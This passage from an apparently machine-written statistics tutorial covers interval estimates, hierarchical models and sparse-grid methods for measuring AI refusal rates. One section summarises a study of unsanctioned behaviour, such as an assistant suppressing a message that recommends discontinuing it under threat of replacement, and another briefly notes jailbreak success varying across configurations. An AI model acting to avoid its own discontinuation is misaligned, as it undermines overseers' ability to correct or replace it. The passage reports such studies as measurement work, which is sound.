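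Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items, since nearly all the versions tested produced intervals that were too narrow. The smooth bootstrap kept its coverage on numerical scores, but its intervals became needlessly wide as samples grew. In a demonstration with real answers to 20 support tickets, ordinary percentile bootstrap intervals for the difference between two prompts contained the true difference 88% of the time, compared with 82% for bootstrap intervals adjusted for bias and skew.

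The simulations behind these recommendations covered true pass rates from 2% to 98% and many distributions of numerical scores, including strongly skewed ones and one in which 70% of the scores were zero. Arawjo also drew small samples from real benchmark results, treating the full benchmark as the truth. In a final test of the whole package, with 717,600 calls of 15 to 1,000 items each, coverage was close to 95%.

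None of this validates the package for repeated samples. It accepts several runs per item and adapts its intervals for them, but Arawjo leaves validating those intervals to future work. The scenarios also vary the distribution of scores but don't group items under shared requests. If the tester enters her 1,000 labels as 1,000 separate items, the package will treat them as independent and give a Wilson interval of 8.3% to 12.0%.

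She can avoid both problems by entering one number per prompt, its observed refusal rate. The invented study then has 50 items with scores from 0 to 1, 29 of them zero, which is close to a case the simulations did cover. If the prompts are paraphrases of a smaller number of requests, she should first average the rates of the prompts for each request. With ten requests she would have ten items, too few for evalstats to report an interval.

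## Hierarchical models for behavior rates

A hierarchical model treats the per-prompt rates as draws from a distribution and estimates that distribution from all the counts together. It can improve the estimate for a single prompt and predict the rate for a new combination of request and template, whereas a clustered standard error only gives an interval for the overall rate. However, the tester has to assume a shape for the distribution.

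### The beta-binomial model

In the simplest version, the per-prompt rates follow a beta distribution. The number of refusals from each prompt follows a binomial distribution, which describes $k$ independent samples with the same rate:

$$p_i \sim \text{Beta}(a,b), \qquad x_i \sim \text{Binomial}(k, p_i).$$

The tester sees only the counts $x_i$, so she averages over all the values that $p_i$ could have. The probability of $x$ refusals from a random prompt is then

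$$P(x) = \binom{k}{x}\,\frac{\mathcal{B}(a+x,\; b+k-x)}{\mathcal{B}(a,b)},$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ is the beta function, the constant that makes a beta density integrate to 1. Software finds the values of $a$ and $b$ that make the observed counts most probable. She can also get a quick estimate by hand, because the intraclass correlation of this model is $1/(a+b+1)$. In the invented study with 50 prompts and 20 samples each, the average was 10% and the intraclass correlation about 1/3. So $a+b$ is about 2, which gives Beta(0.2, 1.8).

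Once she has $a$ and $b$, the estimated rate of a prompt with $x$ refusals in $k$ samples is

$$\frac{a+x}{a+b+k},$$

as if every prompt had started with 0.2 refusals and 1.8 answers before she sampled it.

| Refusals (invented) | Observed rate | Estimate from the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 in 20 | 0% | 0.9% |
| 5 in 20 | 25% | 23.6% |
| 15 in 20 | 75% | 69.1% |
| 0 in 5 | 0% | 2.9% |
| 5 in 5 | 100% | 74.3% |

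Statisticians call this partial pooling. Each estimate lies between the prompt's own rate and the 10% average. The prompt's own rate gets a weight of $k/(k+a+b)$, which is 91% with 20 samples and 71% with five.

### When the other prompts mislead

The hierarchical model estimates the average and spread of the rates from the other prompts. If a prompt produces no refusals in 20 samples, we can conclude from those samples alone, with 95% confidence, only that its refusal rate is below 14%. The hierarchical model puts 95% of the probability below about 5%, because more than half of the other prompts also produced no refusals.

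This is reasonable if the tester knows nothing in advance that distinguishes one prompt from another. Suppose she adds a question about disabling an employer's security software to her 50 harmless questions, samples it twice and gets two refusals. The hierarchical model estimates a refusal rate of $2.2/4 = 55\%$. If the language model always refuses such questions, the estimate is 45 percentage points too low, because it also draws on the 50 harmless questions. She can avoid this by giving each kind of prompt its own average in the hierarchical model.

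Partial pooling hardly matters for the overall rate when every prompt has the same number of samples. The average of the pooled estimates is still 10%, and the model gives the same standard error as the two-part formula, 2.6 points. Pooling helps more when sample sizes are uneven or when decisions are about individual prompts.

The pooled estimates also vary less than the true rates. In the invented study, the observed rates had a variance of 0.033 and the estimated variance of the true rates was 0.030, but the pooled estimates had a variance of only 0.027. To estimate the share of prompts with a rate above 50%, she should use the fitted beta distribution rather than count the pooled estimates above 50%.

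### A logistic model for requests and templates

The beta-binomial model has one level of variation, so it can't separate requests from templates. A logistic mixed model can, by adding up effects on the log-odds scale:

$$\log\frac{p_{rt}}{1-p_{rt}} = \beta_0 + R_r + T_t + P_{rt}.$$

As in the earlier model for crossed designs, $R_r$ and $T_t$ are the effects of the request and the template. The intercept is $\beta_0$, and $P_{rt}$ is an extra effect for the particular prompt. The request, template and prompt effects are random, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and its own variance. The model is "mixed" because it combines these random effects with fixed quantities such as the intercept.

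The hierarchical model has no separate term for repeated samples, because the rate $p_{rt}$ already determines the sample-level variance. The tester still needs repeated samples to distinguish prompt effects from chance variation.

Effects add on the log-odds scale because rates can't go below 0% or above 100%. A template effect of 1 raises a rate of 1% to 2.7% and a rate of 50% to 73%.

### The intercept is not the average rate

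Suppose the estimated intercept is −3 and the estimated variances are 2.4 for requests, 0.4 for templates and 1.2 for prompts. The total variance is 4, so the standard deviation of the log-odds is 2. The model's average refusal rate is then about 13%. Converting the intercept alone to a probability gives $1/(1+e^3) = 4.7\%$, which understates the average rate.

The 4.7% is the rate of a prompt whose random effects add up to zero, which makes it the median prompt. A prompt one standard deviation above it has log-odds of −1 and a rate of 26.9%, while a prompt one standard deviation below has a rate of 0.7%. The first is 22 points above the median prompt and the second only 4 points below, so the average is well above the median. The correct average is

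$$\int \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0 + \sigma z)}}\,\phi(z)\,dz,$$

where $\sigma$ is the total standard deviation and $\phi$ is the standard normal density. A common shortcut divides the intercept by $\sqrt{1+0.346\,\sigma^2}$ before converting it, which gives 12.5% here. With a Bayesian fit, simulation gives the interval as well:

1. Take one plausible set of values for the intercept and the variances from the fitted model.
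2. Draw 10,000 sets of random effects from normal distributions with those variances and add each to the intercept.
3. Convert the results to probabilities and average them.
4. Repeat for several thousand sets of values. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the averages are the ends of the interval.

For a claim about one fixed template, she keeps that template's estimated effect and draws only the request and prompt effects.

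Ranking language models by intercept can reverse their order by average rate. A second model with an intercept of −2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a higher median rate than the first model (7.6% versus 4.7%) but a lower average rate (8.3% versus 13%).

### HiBayES

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, describe a framework and a Python package that AISI developed for such models. HiBayES is Bayesian, so every unknown quantity needs a prior, the distribution that the analyst assumes before seeing the data. In one example, the log-odds that model $i$ answers correctly in subdomain $k$ of domain $j$ is

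$$\mu + \sigma_M z_i + \sigma_D z_{ij} + \sigma_S z_{ijk}.$$

The overall level $\mu$ and every $z$ have standard normal priors. Each $\sigma$, which controls how far models, domains or subdomains differ, has a half-normal prior (the positive half of a normal curve) with a scale of 0.1. The software runs four Markov chains and keeps 2,000 to 4,000 values from each. These chains are random sequences that visit parameter values in proportion to their probability given the data.

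HiBayES chooses between statistical models using the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC). WAIC estimates how well a model would predict new data by measuring how well it predicts the observed data and subtracting a penalty for the number of parameters it effectively uses. In the usual calculation, the new data are more samples from the same prompts, so a tester who wants to predict behavior on new prompts should fit the model with some prompts left out entirely and test it on those.

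The paper's three examples concern capability. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. HiBayES estimated its accuracy at 47% (interval 44% to 49%) on coding and 84% (83% to 85%) on reasoning. Pooling all the answers gives an overall accuracy of 78%, while HiBayES gives about 66%, halfway between the domains. The figures differ because pooling weights every question equally, while HiBayES weights the two domains equally. Luettgau and colleagues call the pooled figure an overestimate, which is true only if the goal is an average that weights domains equally.

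In the second example, HiBayES and ordinary t-tests both found GPT-4o more accurate than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a coding benchmark and a reading benchmark. In both examples, Luettgau and colleagues argue that conventional error bars are misleadingly narrow. But their plots compare conventional bars of one standard error with HiBayES intervals of 95%, and a 95% interval is about twice as wide for the same data. With 1,000 questions and an accuracy of 37%, the simple 95% interval and the HiBayES interval are both 34% to 40%. Partial pooling made almost no difference because the groups were large.

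The third example is more relevant to behavior rates. Four AI models attempted the 165 tasks of GAIA, two of them at several levels of reasoning effort, for 11,650 runs. Most tasks had success rates at or near 0% or 100%. Judged by WAIC, a beta-binomial model that included reasoning effort predicted the data better than either a binomial model with the same terms or one without reasoning effort.

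This supports letting rates vary more than a plain binomial model allows, but it doesn't show that a beta distribution is better than a normal random effect. The beta-binomial version gives every combination of model, task and effort its own rate. The binomial version, as Luettgau and colleagues print it, has task effects that are the same for all four models. A fairer comparison would give the binomial model a normal random effect for each combination, like $P_{rt}$ above.

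Luettgau and colleagues also claim that HiBayES gives robust estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. The smallest group in the first two examples has 257 questions. The GAIA tasks had about ten runs per model and setting, but each model had at least 789 runs in total. None of the examples compares the intervals with a known true rate, so they can't establish whether coverage holds in small evaluations. Bowyer and colleagues' simulations provide better support, because their Bayesian model of grouped questions kept its coverage even in small tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES*, a short web summary, adds that the framework can reduce the data that testers need. That is plausible when the groups really are alike, since partial pooling uses data from all the groups to estimate each group's rate.

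One of Luettgau and colleagues' decision rules is unsafe because it treats two models as performing equally well whenever the narrower of their intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. Suppose one model's refusal rate has an interval of 10% to 12%, and another's, from a handful of samples, has an interval of 2% to 30%. Under the rule, the models count as equally good, although the second rate could be nearly three times the first. A claim of equivalence requires an interval for the difference that excludes any difference large enough to matter.

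### NIST's mixed models

In a NIST report, Keller and colleagues fit logistic mixed models to results from 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite, a multilingual exam. For generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, the simple average with its usual standard error gave the widest intervals. Running more trials per question and averaging them narrowed the intervals, and the mixed model narrowed them further. The accuracy estimates were similar. NIST's summary shows the interval widths in a chart but doesn't give the numbers.

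Keller and colleagues found in simulations that hierarchical models can give correct estimates of generalized accuracy, but NIST adds that the model must be well specified. If the assumed distribution of question difficulty is wrong, a narrower interval may understate the uncertainty.

The variance results can also help testers decide how to spend their budget. A set of the tested models averaged about 83% on two BIG-bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. Compared with the logic task, the models answered any given table question more consistently, and the table questions differed more from each other. A tester with more budget would therefore gain more from writing new table questions than from rerunning the existing ones.

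The mixed model also estimates how difficult each question is. In GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were especially hard for the tested models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimates. NIST suggests using such estimates to find problematic questions. In a refusal study, the prompts with the largest estimated effects are similarly worth rereading first, because a paraphrase that changed the request would probably be among them.

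### Applications to behavior

Most published demonstrations, including all those above, measure whether answers are correct. The largest behavioral application, AISI's *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), examines unsanctioned behavior, such as an assistant suppressing a message that recommends discontinuing it. The researchers collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated environments and randomly varied 12 factors, including whether humans threatened to replace the model and whether its goals conflicted with the humans' goals.

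One study used the HiBayES package to fit a logistic regression with an effect for each factor and a separate intercept for each pair of model and environment. Factors that bear on a model's strategic interests, such as threats and conflicting goals, explained about as much of the behavior as other factors, such as instructions and irrelevant content. Stated goals and goal conflicts raised the behavior rate in 92% of the cases where they had a clear effect.

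The intercepts in this regression have independent priors with a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 3, so a low rate in one environment doesn't pull down the estimate in another. The regression therefore isn't hierarchical in the sense above, despite the package's name. Independent priors suit data in which Llama 3.3 70B showed the behavior in 7,107 of 7,118 runs in one environment and in none of 3,538 in another. But in a model that covers all environments, the factor effects are the same everywhere, and environments with more samples would dominate the estimates of those effects. Järviniemi and colleagues reweighted the data to prevent this and call the reweighting somewhat unprincipled. They describe a hierarchical alternative, where each model's sensitivity to a factor varies across environments around a typical value, but they didn't use it because it would have needed many more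 environments to give precise results.

Other behavioral studies fit full mixed models. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), which tested how chatbots handle delusional and distressed users, included random effects for the persona and the conversation, since turns in one conversation aren't independent. *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026) modeled whether the open model Gemma reasoned before answering, and let both the baseline rate and the effect of the experimental condition vary between questions. If the effect isn't allowed to vary, a condition that strongly affects a few questions can look like it has a reliable effect on questions in general.

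By contrast, the logistic regression that Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues fitted to false refusals has no random effects. Its coefficient for Black personas was 2.62, which means the odds of refusal were about 14 times those for the reference category. Each text to be labeled appeared in ten prompts, but the predictors don't include the text. The coefficient may still be about right, but intervals that don't account for this grouping are unreliable for new texts.

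### Priors when prompts are few

With few prompts, the data contain little information about the spread of the rates, so the estimate of that spread depends heavily on the prior. In HiBayES's first example, the overall accuracy is estimated from two domains. A t interval that treated them as two random draws would cover every possible accuracy. Any narrower interval for domains in general depends on the prior for how much domains differ.

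Default priors can also be far off for behavior rates. A tester might use the half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 for the spread between prompts. If the standard deviation is 0.1 and the typical rate is 10%, 95% of prompts have rates between 8% and 12%. The standard deviation estimated from the 50 invented prompts is about 2.6. Even the wider prior that Luettgau and colleagues use for GAIA tasks, with a scale of 0.5, assigns a probability of only about 1 in 16,000 to a standard deviation above 2. Data from 50 prompts with 20 samples each would probably outweigh either prior, but data from a few prompts with a few samples each might not.

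Even with over 600,000 samples, Järviniemi and colleagues report that for six of the 23 models, the estimated role of strategic factors largely reflects the priors, and they left those models out of the comparison. A tester can check how much the prior matters by refitting with half the prior's original scale and again with twice that scale. If the interval changes noticeably, she should report all three results.

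### Prompts that always or never show the behavior

A normal distribution has a single peak on the log-odds scale. If a model always refuses some prompts and never refuses others, the log-odds form two groups at plus and minus infinity. Suppose 45 prompts give no refusals in 20 samples and five give 20 refusals each. Increasing the standard deviation, with the intercept moving to match, always makes these counts more probable, so no finite standard deviation fits best. Depending on the software, the tester gets a warning, an arbitrary large number or a result that depends on the prior. The problem is milder for the beta-binomial model because its best fit, in the limit where $a+b$ equals zero, is the all-or-nothing model with an average rate of 10%.

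A related failure occurs when nearly every response shows the behavior. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) fitted logistic mixed models to several features of chatbot replies, with random effects for participants and statements. Two features were so common that too few replies lacked them for the estimates to be stable. One of these two models was singular, meaning the software couldn't estimate all the random-effect variances as separate positive numbers, and the other was nearly singular. The study reports both fits but leaves them out of its conclusions.

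When the counts are less extreme, a beta and a normal distribution can fit equally well. The table shows how many of the 50 invented prompts each model predicts at each level of refusals. The logistic model has an intercept of −4 and a standard deviation of 2.6.

| Refusals in 20 samples (invented) | Observed prompts | Same rate for every prompt | Beta-binomial | Logistic mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
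| 0 | 29 | 6.1 | 29.1 | 28.4 |
| 1 to 3 | 12 | 37.3 | 11.1 | 12.7 |
| 4 to 8 | 6 | 6.6 | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| 9 or more | 3 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 |

The counts clearly rule out a single rate for all prompts, but they don't distinguish between the other two models. Both put the average rate near 10%, but the beta-binomial model predicts that 73% of prompts would produce at least one refusal in 1,000 samples, while the logistic model predicts 89%. The tester can rely on either model for the average, but not for the share of prompts that would produce at least one refusal in far more samples than she took.

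### Checking the fit

The comparison in the table is a posterior predictive check. The tester simulates new counts from the fitted model and compares them with the real ones, especially for prompts with no refusals or only refusals. Luettgau and colleagues recommend this check but don't demonstrate it. They also recommend prior predictive checks, which simulate rates from the priors alone. Such a check would reveal a prior that places almost every prompt's rate between 8% and 12%.

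Convergence checks test only whether the computation worked, so a model that fits badly can still pass them. Analysts measure whether the chains agree with a statistic called $\hat R$, which should be close to 1. The software should also report few or no "divergences", which are warnings that it may have missed part of the distribution. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the four chains didn't all converge in some of their regressions, and discarded the chains with a lower likelihood than the best ones. This is reasonable if the discarded chains were stuck, but disagreement can also mean that the data allow two different explanations. Rerunning the chains from new starting points would help distinguish these cases.

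*Reasoning-Token Spikes* set aside any extended model that failed to converge or gave a singular fit, and treated it as no better than the simpler model. This rule makes it clear which model to interpret, but a failed fit isn't evidence that the extra effect is absent.

For a more demanding test, Järviniemi and colleagues drew 30 samples from each of a random subset of their configurations, for selected models and environments. They used these samples to estimate the true rate at each configuration, and thus how well any statistical model of the factors could predict the behavior. A regression that included extra details of each environment captured about half of what was predictable on average, and the main 12-factor version often captured much less. The factor effects in the 12-factor version are therefore averages over many differences that it leaves out, and they may predict behavior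 poorly in any one configuration.

### When clustering is enough

A tester who wants only a single overall rate often doesn't need a hierarchical model. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent 141 prompts about protein design to 19 models, five times each. They used generalized estimating equations and estimated that the odds of refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. This method estimates average effects directly and bases its standard errors on clusters, so it assumes no distribution for the prompt effects.

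The 95% interval for that ratio runs from 14.6 to 30.3 with prompts as clusters and from 5.7 to 77.6 with models as clusters, which is about 3.6 times as wide on a logarithmic scale. Weidener and colleagues report both. The wider interval suits a claim about providers better because only four of the 19 models came from Anthropic, and with so few, even that interval may be too narrow. A mixed model with random effects for prompts alone would leave out variation between models, as the narrower interval does, so a tester who uses a hierarchical model still has to decide what she drew at random.

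tidyverse's documentation for vitals, an R package for evaluating language models, recommends mixed or Bayesian hierarchical models whenever an evaluation repeats its samples. It warns that ignoring the grouping will "under-power the statistical analysis". This can happen when two models answer the same prompts and the analysis ignores the pairing. For a single rate the error usually goes the other way, and the interval comes out too narrow.

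A practical approach is to compute the clustered interval first, then fit a hierarchical model if the study needs estimates for single prompts, separate variances for requests and templates, or sensible results from very uneven samples. With equal samples per prompt, the model's average rate should be close to the plain average. If it isn't, the tester has probably reported the intercept, or the assumed distribution or the priors don't suit the data.

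## Estimating many templates from a sparse set of runs

Running every request in every template soon becomes impractical as the number of templates grows. Suppose a tester wants the refusal rates of 100 templates over the same 200 requests. The grid has 20,000 cells, one for each combination, but she can make only 400 runs. That is enough to cover 2% of the cells, or to run all 200 requests in two templates.

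If she divides the runs evenly, each template gets four. Suppose every cell in this invented grid has a true refusal rate of 10%. About 66% of templates will then show no refusals ($0.9^4$), 29% will show one, and 5% will show two or more. The observed template rates will have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.09/4}$, or 15 percentage points, even though the true rates are identical. About five templates will seem to trigger refusals at least half the time.

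She therefore shouldn't use such data to name the worst template. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top-ranked prompt often changes between evaluations, especially when budgets are small. She might still try to estimate how the 100 rates are distributed, including the median and the rate that only five templates exceed.

### How PromptEval fills in the grid

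Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced PromptEval, which estimates this distribution from a small share of the cells. They worked with correct answers, but the same equations apply to refusals. The probability of a refusal for request $r$ in template $t$ is

$$p_{tr} = \frac{1}{1+\exp[-(\theta_t - \beta_r)]},$$

where $\theta_t$ is the template's effect and $\beta_r$ is the request's effect. A request with a high $\beta_r$ is one that the language model rarely refuses. This is the earlier logistic model for requests and templates without the extra effect for each prompt.

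The equation comes from item response theory, a family of models for school tests. In the simplest of these models, the Rasch model, a pupil's chance of answering correctly depends only on the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. In PromptEval, templates take the place of pupils.

The Rasch version has 100 template effects and 200 request effects, which is a lot to estimate from 400 labels. To estimate fewer parameters, PromptEval can compute the template effects from covariates, which are measured features of each template. These can be the template's embedding reduced to 25 numbers, with one coefficient estimated for each number, or counts of features such as colons and line breaks. Templates with similar text then get similar effects, so runs of one template also help estimate the effects of others.

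To choose which cells to run, PromptEval uses two-way balanced sampling:

1. Find the templates with the fewest runs so far and pick one at random.
2. Among the requests not yet run in that template, find those with the fewest runs and pick one at random.
3. Run that cell.
4. Repeat until the budget is spent.

With 400 runs, every template gets four and nearly every request gets two. If the tester drew 400 cells completely at random, about two templates and 26 requests would get no runs.

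After fitting the effects, PromptEval estimates each template's rate by keeping the observed labels and filling in predicted probabilities elsewhere:

$$\hat S_t = \frac{1}{n_R}\Bigl[\sum_{r \text{ observed}} Y_{tr} + \sum_{r \text{ not observed}} \hat p_{tr}\Bigr].$$

Here $n_R$ is the number of requests. Sorting the estimates $\hat S_t$ gives the median and other quantiles. In the tester's grid, only four of the 200 terms for each template are observed labels, and the other 98% are predictions.

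### A grid of 18 cells

The grid below is a made-up example with three templates and six requests. The tester ran 12 of the 18 cells, and the percentages are predictions for the other six.

| Request (invented) | Template A | Template B | Template C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refused | Answered | 9% |
| 2 | Answered | Refused | 9% |
| 3 | Refused | 50% | Answered |
| 4 | Refused | 50% | Answered |
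| 5 | 91% | Refused | Answered |
| 6 | 91% | Answered | Refused |
| Raw rate | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| PromptEval estimate | 80% | 50% | 20% |

We fit the Rasch version by maximum likelihood, which makes the predicted probabilities in each template's observed cells add up to its number of refusals. The same holds for each request. Only differences between effects matter, so we can set template B's effect to 0. The estimated effects are then 1.51 for A and −1.51 for C, with request effects of 0.76 for requests 1 and 2, 0 for requests 3 and 4, and −0.76 for requests 5 and 6. For example, the predicted probabilities for template A's observed cells are 0.68, 0.68, 0.82 and 0.82, which add up to its three refusals.

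For request 1 in template C, the log-odds are −1.51 − 0.76 = −2.27, or a probability of 9%. The estimate for C is $(1 + 0.09 + 0.09)/6$, or 20%. This is lower than the raw rate of 25% because the two requests missing from C seem less likely to trigger refusals than the four that were run.

The estimates are also more spread out than they should be. Maximum likelihood fits an effect for each request from the same two labels it uses to compare templates, and with exactly two runs per request this doubles the estimated log-odds gaps between templates. Conditional maximum likelihood, which first cancels out the request effects, gives gaps of 0.76 here instead of 1.51. The bias shrinks as requests get more runs, but the tester's 400 runs also give her only about two per request. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025) used a stricter rule for its own sparse grids, keeping every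 row and column connected through at least three observations, which would take at least 600 runs for 200 requests.

### Results on accuracy benchmarks

Maia Polo and colleagues tested PromptEval on grids where they already had the result for every cell. For MMLU, they ran 15 open models with 100 templates on each of 57 subjects. They reused Mizrahi and colleagues' data for BIG-bench Hard (11 models, 136 to 188 templates) and LMENTRY (16 models, 226 to 259 templates). They then estimated the distribution from only 200, 400, 800 or 1,600 cells per task. The baseline used each template's raw average from the same balanced sample.

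All versions of PromptEval generally had much smaller errors than the baseline of raw averages, and the versions with covariates did best. Two hundred runs gave accurate medians, but extreme quantiles usually needed more. The best-known claim is that PromptEval can accurately estimate quantiles over 100 MMLU templates with only as many runs as two single-template evaluations, or about 490 for a subject of average size. When Maia Polo and colleagues kept only a fifth of the templates, the advantage over raw averages shrank, as expected, since each template got five times as many runs.

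In another test, GPT-4o-mini acted as a judge and compared answers using 100 different instruction templates. PromptEval again gave better estimates than the raw averages, using about 2% of the 80,500 possible judgments. The ranking of the four judged models changed in 36% of the templates.

Raw averages are easy to beat because they are so noisy with only four runs per template. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) provides a stronger baseline on the same grids. Its method ignores which requests each template received and treats each template's count as binomial. It extends the beta-binomial model by assuming that the template rates follow a mixture of one to four beta distributions. Ignoring the requests does less harm than one might expect, because a randomly chosen request is refused in a given template with a probability equal to that template's overall rate,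 however much the requests differ.

The error in the table measures how far the estimated distribution of template scores is from the true one. It is the average absolute difference between the true and estimated scores after each set is sorted and the two are paired in order.

| Benchmark and runs | PromptEval, Rasch | PromptEval, covariates | Beta mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 300 | 8.5 points | 5.9 | 3.7 |
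| MMLU, 600 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| MMLU, 1,500 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| BIG-bench Hard, 300 | 8.7 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| BIG-bench Hard, 1,500 | 4.8 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| LMENTRY, 300 | 8.9 | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| LMENTRY, 1,500 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 3.2 |

The beta mixture beat the Rasch version at every budget, which is consistent with the exaggerated gaps in the small grid. Covariates helped a lot on BIG-bench Hard. On LMENTRY, using five times as many runs barely reduced the covariate version's error, probably because the covariates didn't account for some of the differences among those templates.

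These errors are large compared with the differences between templates. Maia Polo and colleagues found that the best and worst MMLU templates were around 10 points apart within a subject for most models. If the scores of 100 templates follow a normal curve, a 10-point range implies a standard deviation of about 2 points. Assigning the overall average to every template would then be off by about 1.6 points on average. This figure is rough, because the range varies by subject and the overall average would itself have to be estimated. Still, with as many runs as two single-template evaluations, PromptEval may do no better than assuming that all templates perform alike. Neither study reports this comparison. At 1,500 runs, the covariate version's error of 1.1 points does suggest that it captured some of the differences between templates.

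*N$^2$* (2025) fills in missing score distributions in the same MMLU data using results from similar language models and subjects. This could save many runs for a developer who has tested earlier versions of a model on the same templates. But Sclar and colleagues found that format effects correlate only weakly between models, so the method would need checking on each new model.

### A template that affects requests differently

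PromptEval assumes that a template shifts the log-odds of refusal by the same amount for every request. Suppose half of the 200 requests are about programs and half are about accounts, and the true rates in two templates are as follows.

| Template (invented) | Programs | Accounts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| Security course | 15% | 5% | 10% |

If the tester runs the security course template only on requests about programs, PromptEval will estimate that the template raises the odds of refusal from 0.053 to 0.176, a factor of about 3.4. The plain template's refusal rate on requests about accounts is 15%, and multiplying the odds by the same factor gives a predicted rate of 37% for the security course template. Its estimated average is then 26%, but its true average is 10%.

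With plenty of runs in all four combinations, the fit would instead predict 10% for each of them. Both template averages would be right, but all four predictions for particular combinations would be wrong. Balanced sampling therefore gives some protection if the tester needs only the templates' averages. But it balances only the number of runs per request, so with four random requests per template, about 12 of the 100 templates would get all four from the same topic. She can prevent this by drawing two requests from each topic.

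The MMLU data contain some evidence of such interactions. Maia Polo and colleagues ranked the templates separately for each subject and measured the agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when there is no agreement. W was below 0.3 for 13 of the 15 models and at most 0.45 for the other two. Chance accounts for part of the disagreement, since many templates differ very little. They also fitted PromptEval to each subject separately, so their results don't show whether it would work on a single grid that mixes topics, as the grids in most refusal studies do.

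Safety tests give a similar hint. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that methods for getting models to comply with harmful requests varied widely in success between configurations, and that the configurations together succeeded on more requests than the best one alone.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a more flexible model that gives each variant of a judge's instructions its own slope, so one variant can exaggerate differences between items and another can flatten them. If the slopes are positive, every template still ranks the requests in the same order, so the model cannot represent the reversal in the example. *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (2026) builds its scores from products of several hidden factors, which can represent reversals. These more flexible models have more parameters to estimate,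 and 400 labels are already too few for the simple version. If the tester knows the topics in advance, it is probably better to give each template a separate effect for each topic and collect more runs.

### Other assumptions that matter for refusals

The tests of PromptEval and the beta mixture on these grids measured correct answers or judges' scores. Item response models have also been useful in safety research. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) collected one response per item from up to 192 language models on eight benchmarks, including tests of refusals and needless refusals. Its grid crosses models with items instead of templates with requests, so a good fit there wouldn't establish that a template has the same effect on every request.

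Refusals are often much rarer than correct answers. At a 10% rate, 400 runs yield about 40 refusals, and two thirds of the templates and about 81% of the requests have none. Maximum likelihood then gives those templates infinitely low effects and those requests infinitely high ones. Software can avoid this by penalizing large effects, but with so little data the penalty strongly influences the estimates. The information one run gives about a template's log-odds is proportional to $p(1-p)$, so matching the precision of a benchmark with 60% accuracy would take about 2.7 times as many runs at a refusal rate of 10%, and 24 times as many at 1%.

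Results on a harder benchmark add to this concern. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the Rasch version to estimate the score of the best template in a shortlist, on MMLU-Pro math questions where the tested models' accuracy was roughly 14% to 40%. On average, the estimates were more than 8 points below the reference with 5% of the cells and about 5 points below with 10%. The reference gives the shortlisted templates nearly equal weight, so even the highest estimate was well below a typical template's true score.

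With 20% or more of the cells, the estimates were 1.3 to 2 points too high, which Zhang and colleagues present as an upward bias from selecting the template with the highest score. Most of this gap probably comes from comparing the best template with something close to an average. When they checked against fresh data, which also covered law questions, the selected template's score was off by only 0.22 points on average.

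That study also departs from PromptEval's assumption of a fixed pool, because a tuning program generated the templates by searching for high scores. PromptEval's quantiles describe only the templates it receives, so if a developer keeps rewriting a system prompt until refusals fall, the distribution over the versions they kept provides little information about other wordings. Maia Polo and colleagues call the choice of templates the key remaining challenge.

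PromptEval also treats each cell as having a single correct label, which is reasonable at temperature zero. At temperature 1, even a complete grid with one run per cell would exaggerate the differences between templates. If every cell had a 10% rate, the 100 template averages would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.09/200}$, or 2.1 percentage points, from sampling alone. A tester who wants the true rates can use predicted probabilities for the observed cells too, instead of their labels. She also has to run some cells more than once to separate interactions from sampling noise.

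### When a random subsample is enough

A tester who wants only the average rate over the whole grid doesn't need PromptEval. She can draw 400 of the 20,000 cells at random and take the mean of the labels. If 40 are refusals, the estimate is 10% with a standard error of 1.5 points, for an interval of 7.1% to 12.9%. The estimate and interval are valid however much the templates and requests differ or interact, because every cell had the same chance of selection. Random sampling also does well in the related problem of choosing a small subset of benchmark questions. Tironi and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that other selection methods rarely beat the mean of a random sample when testers apply them to stronger models.

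Spreading the runs over many templates also makes estimates for new templates and requests more precise. With the invented variances from the crossed design, 400 balanced runs over 100 templates give a standard error of 1.7 points, compared with 4.2 points when the 400 runs cover two templates completely.

To find out whether the templates differ, she can apply the earlier subtraction estimator to the four labels from each template. If they don't differ, the estimated variance between templates has a standard error of about 0.0037. The template variance in the crossed design was 0.003 (a standard deviation of 5.5 points), so 400 runs could easily miss it. With 1,600 runs, the standard error falls to about 0.0008, and a variance of 0.003 would be clearly visible. She would then have good reason to estimate the quantiles too, preferably with both PromptEval and a beta mixture to see whether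 they agree.

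## Correcting rates for the judge's errors

Every estimate so far relies on the judge's labels being correct. If the judge makes mistakes, the share of responses it flags can be far from the true rate, and extra samples only make the estimate of that share more precise. To correct for these mistakes, a tester needs calibration labels, which people give to some of the responses the judge has also labeled.

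### From the flagged share to the true rate

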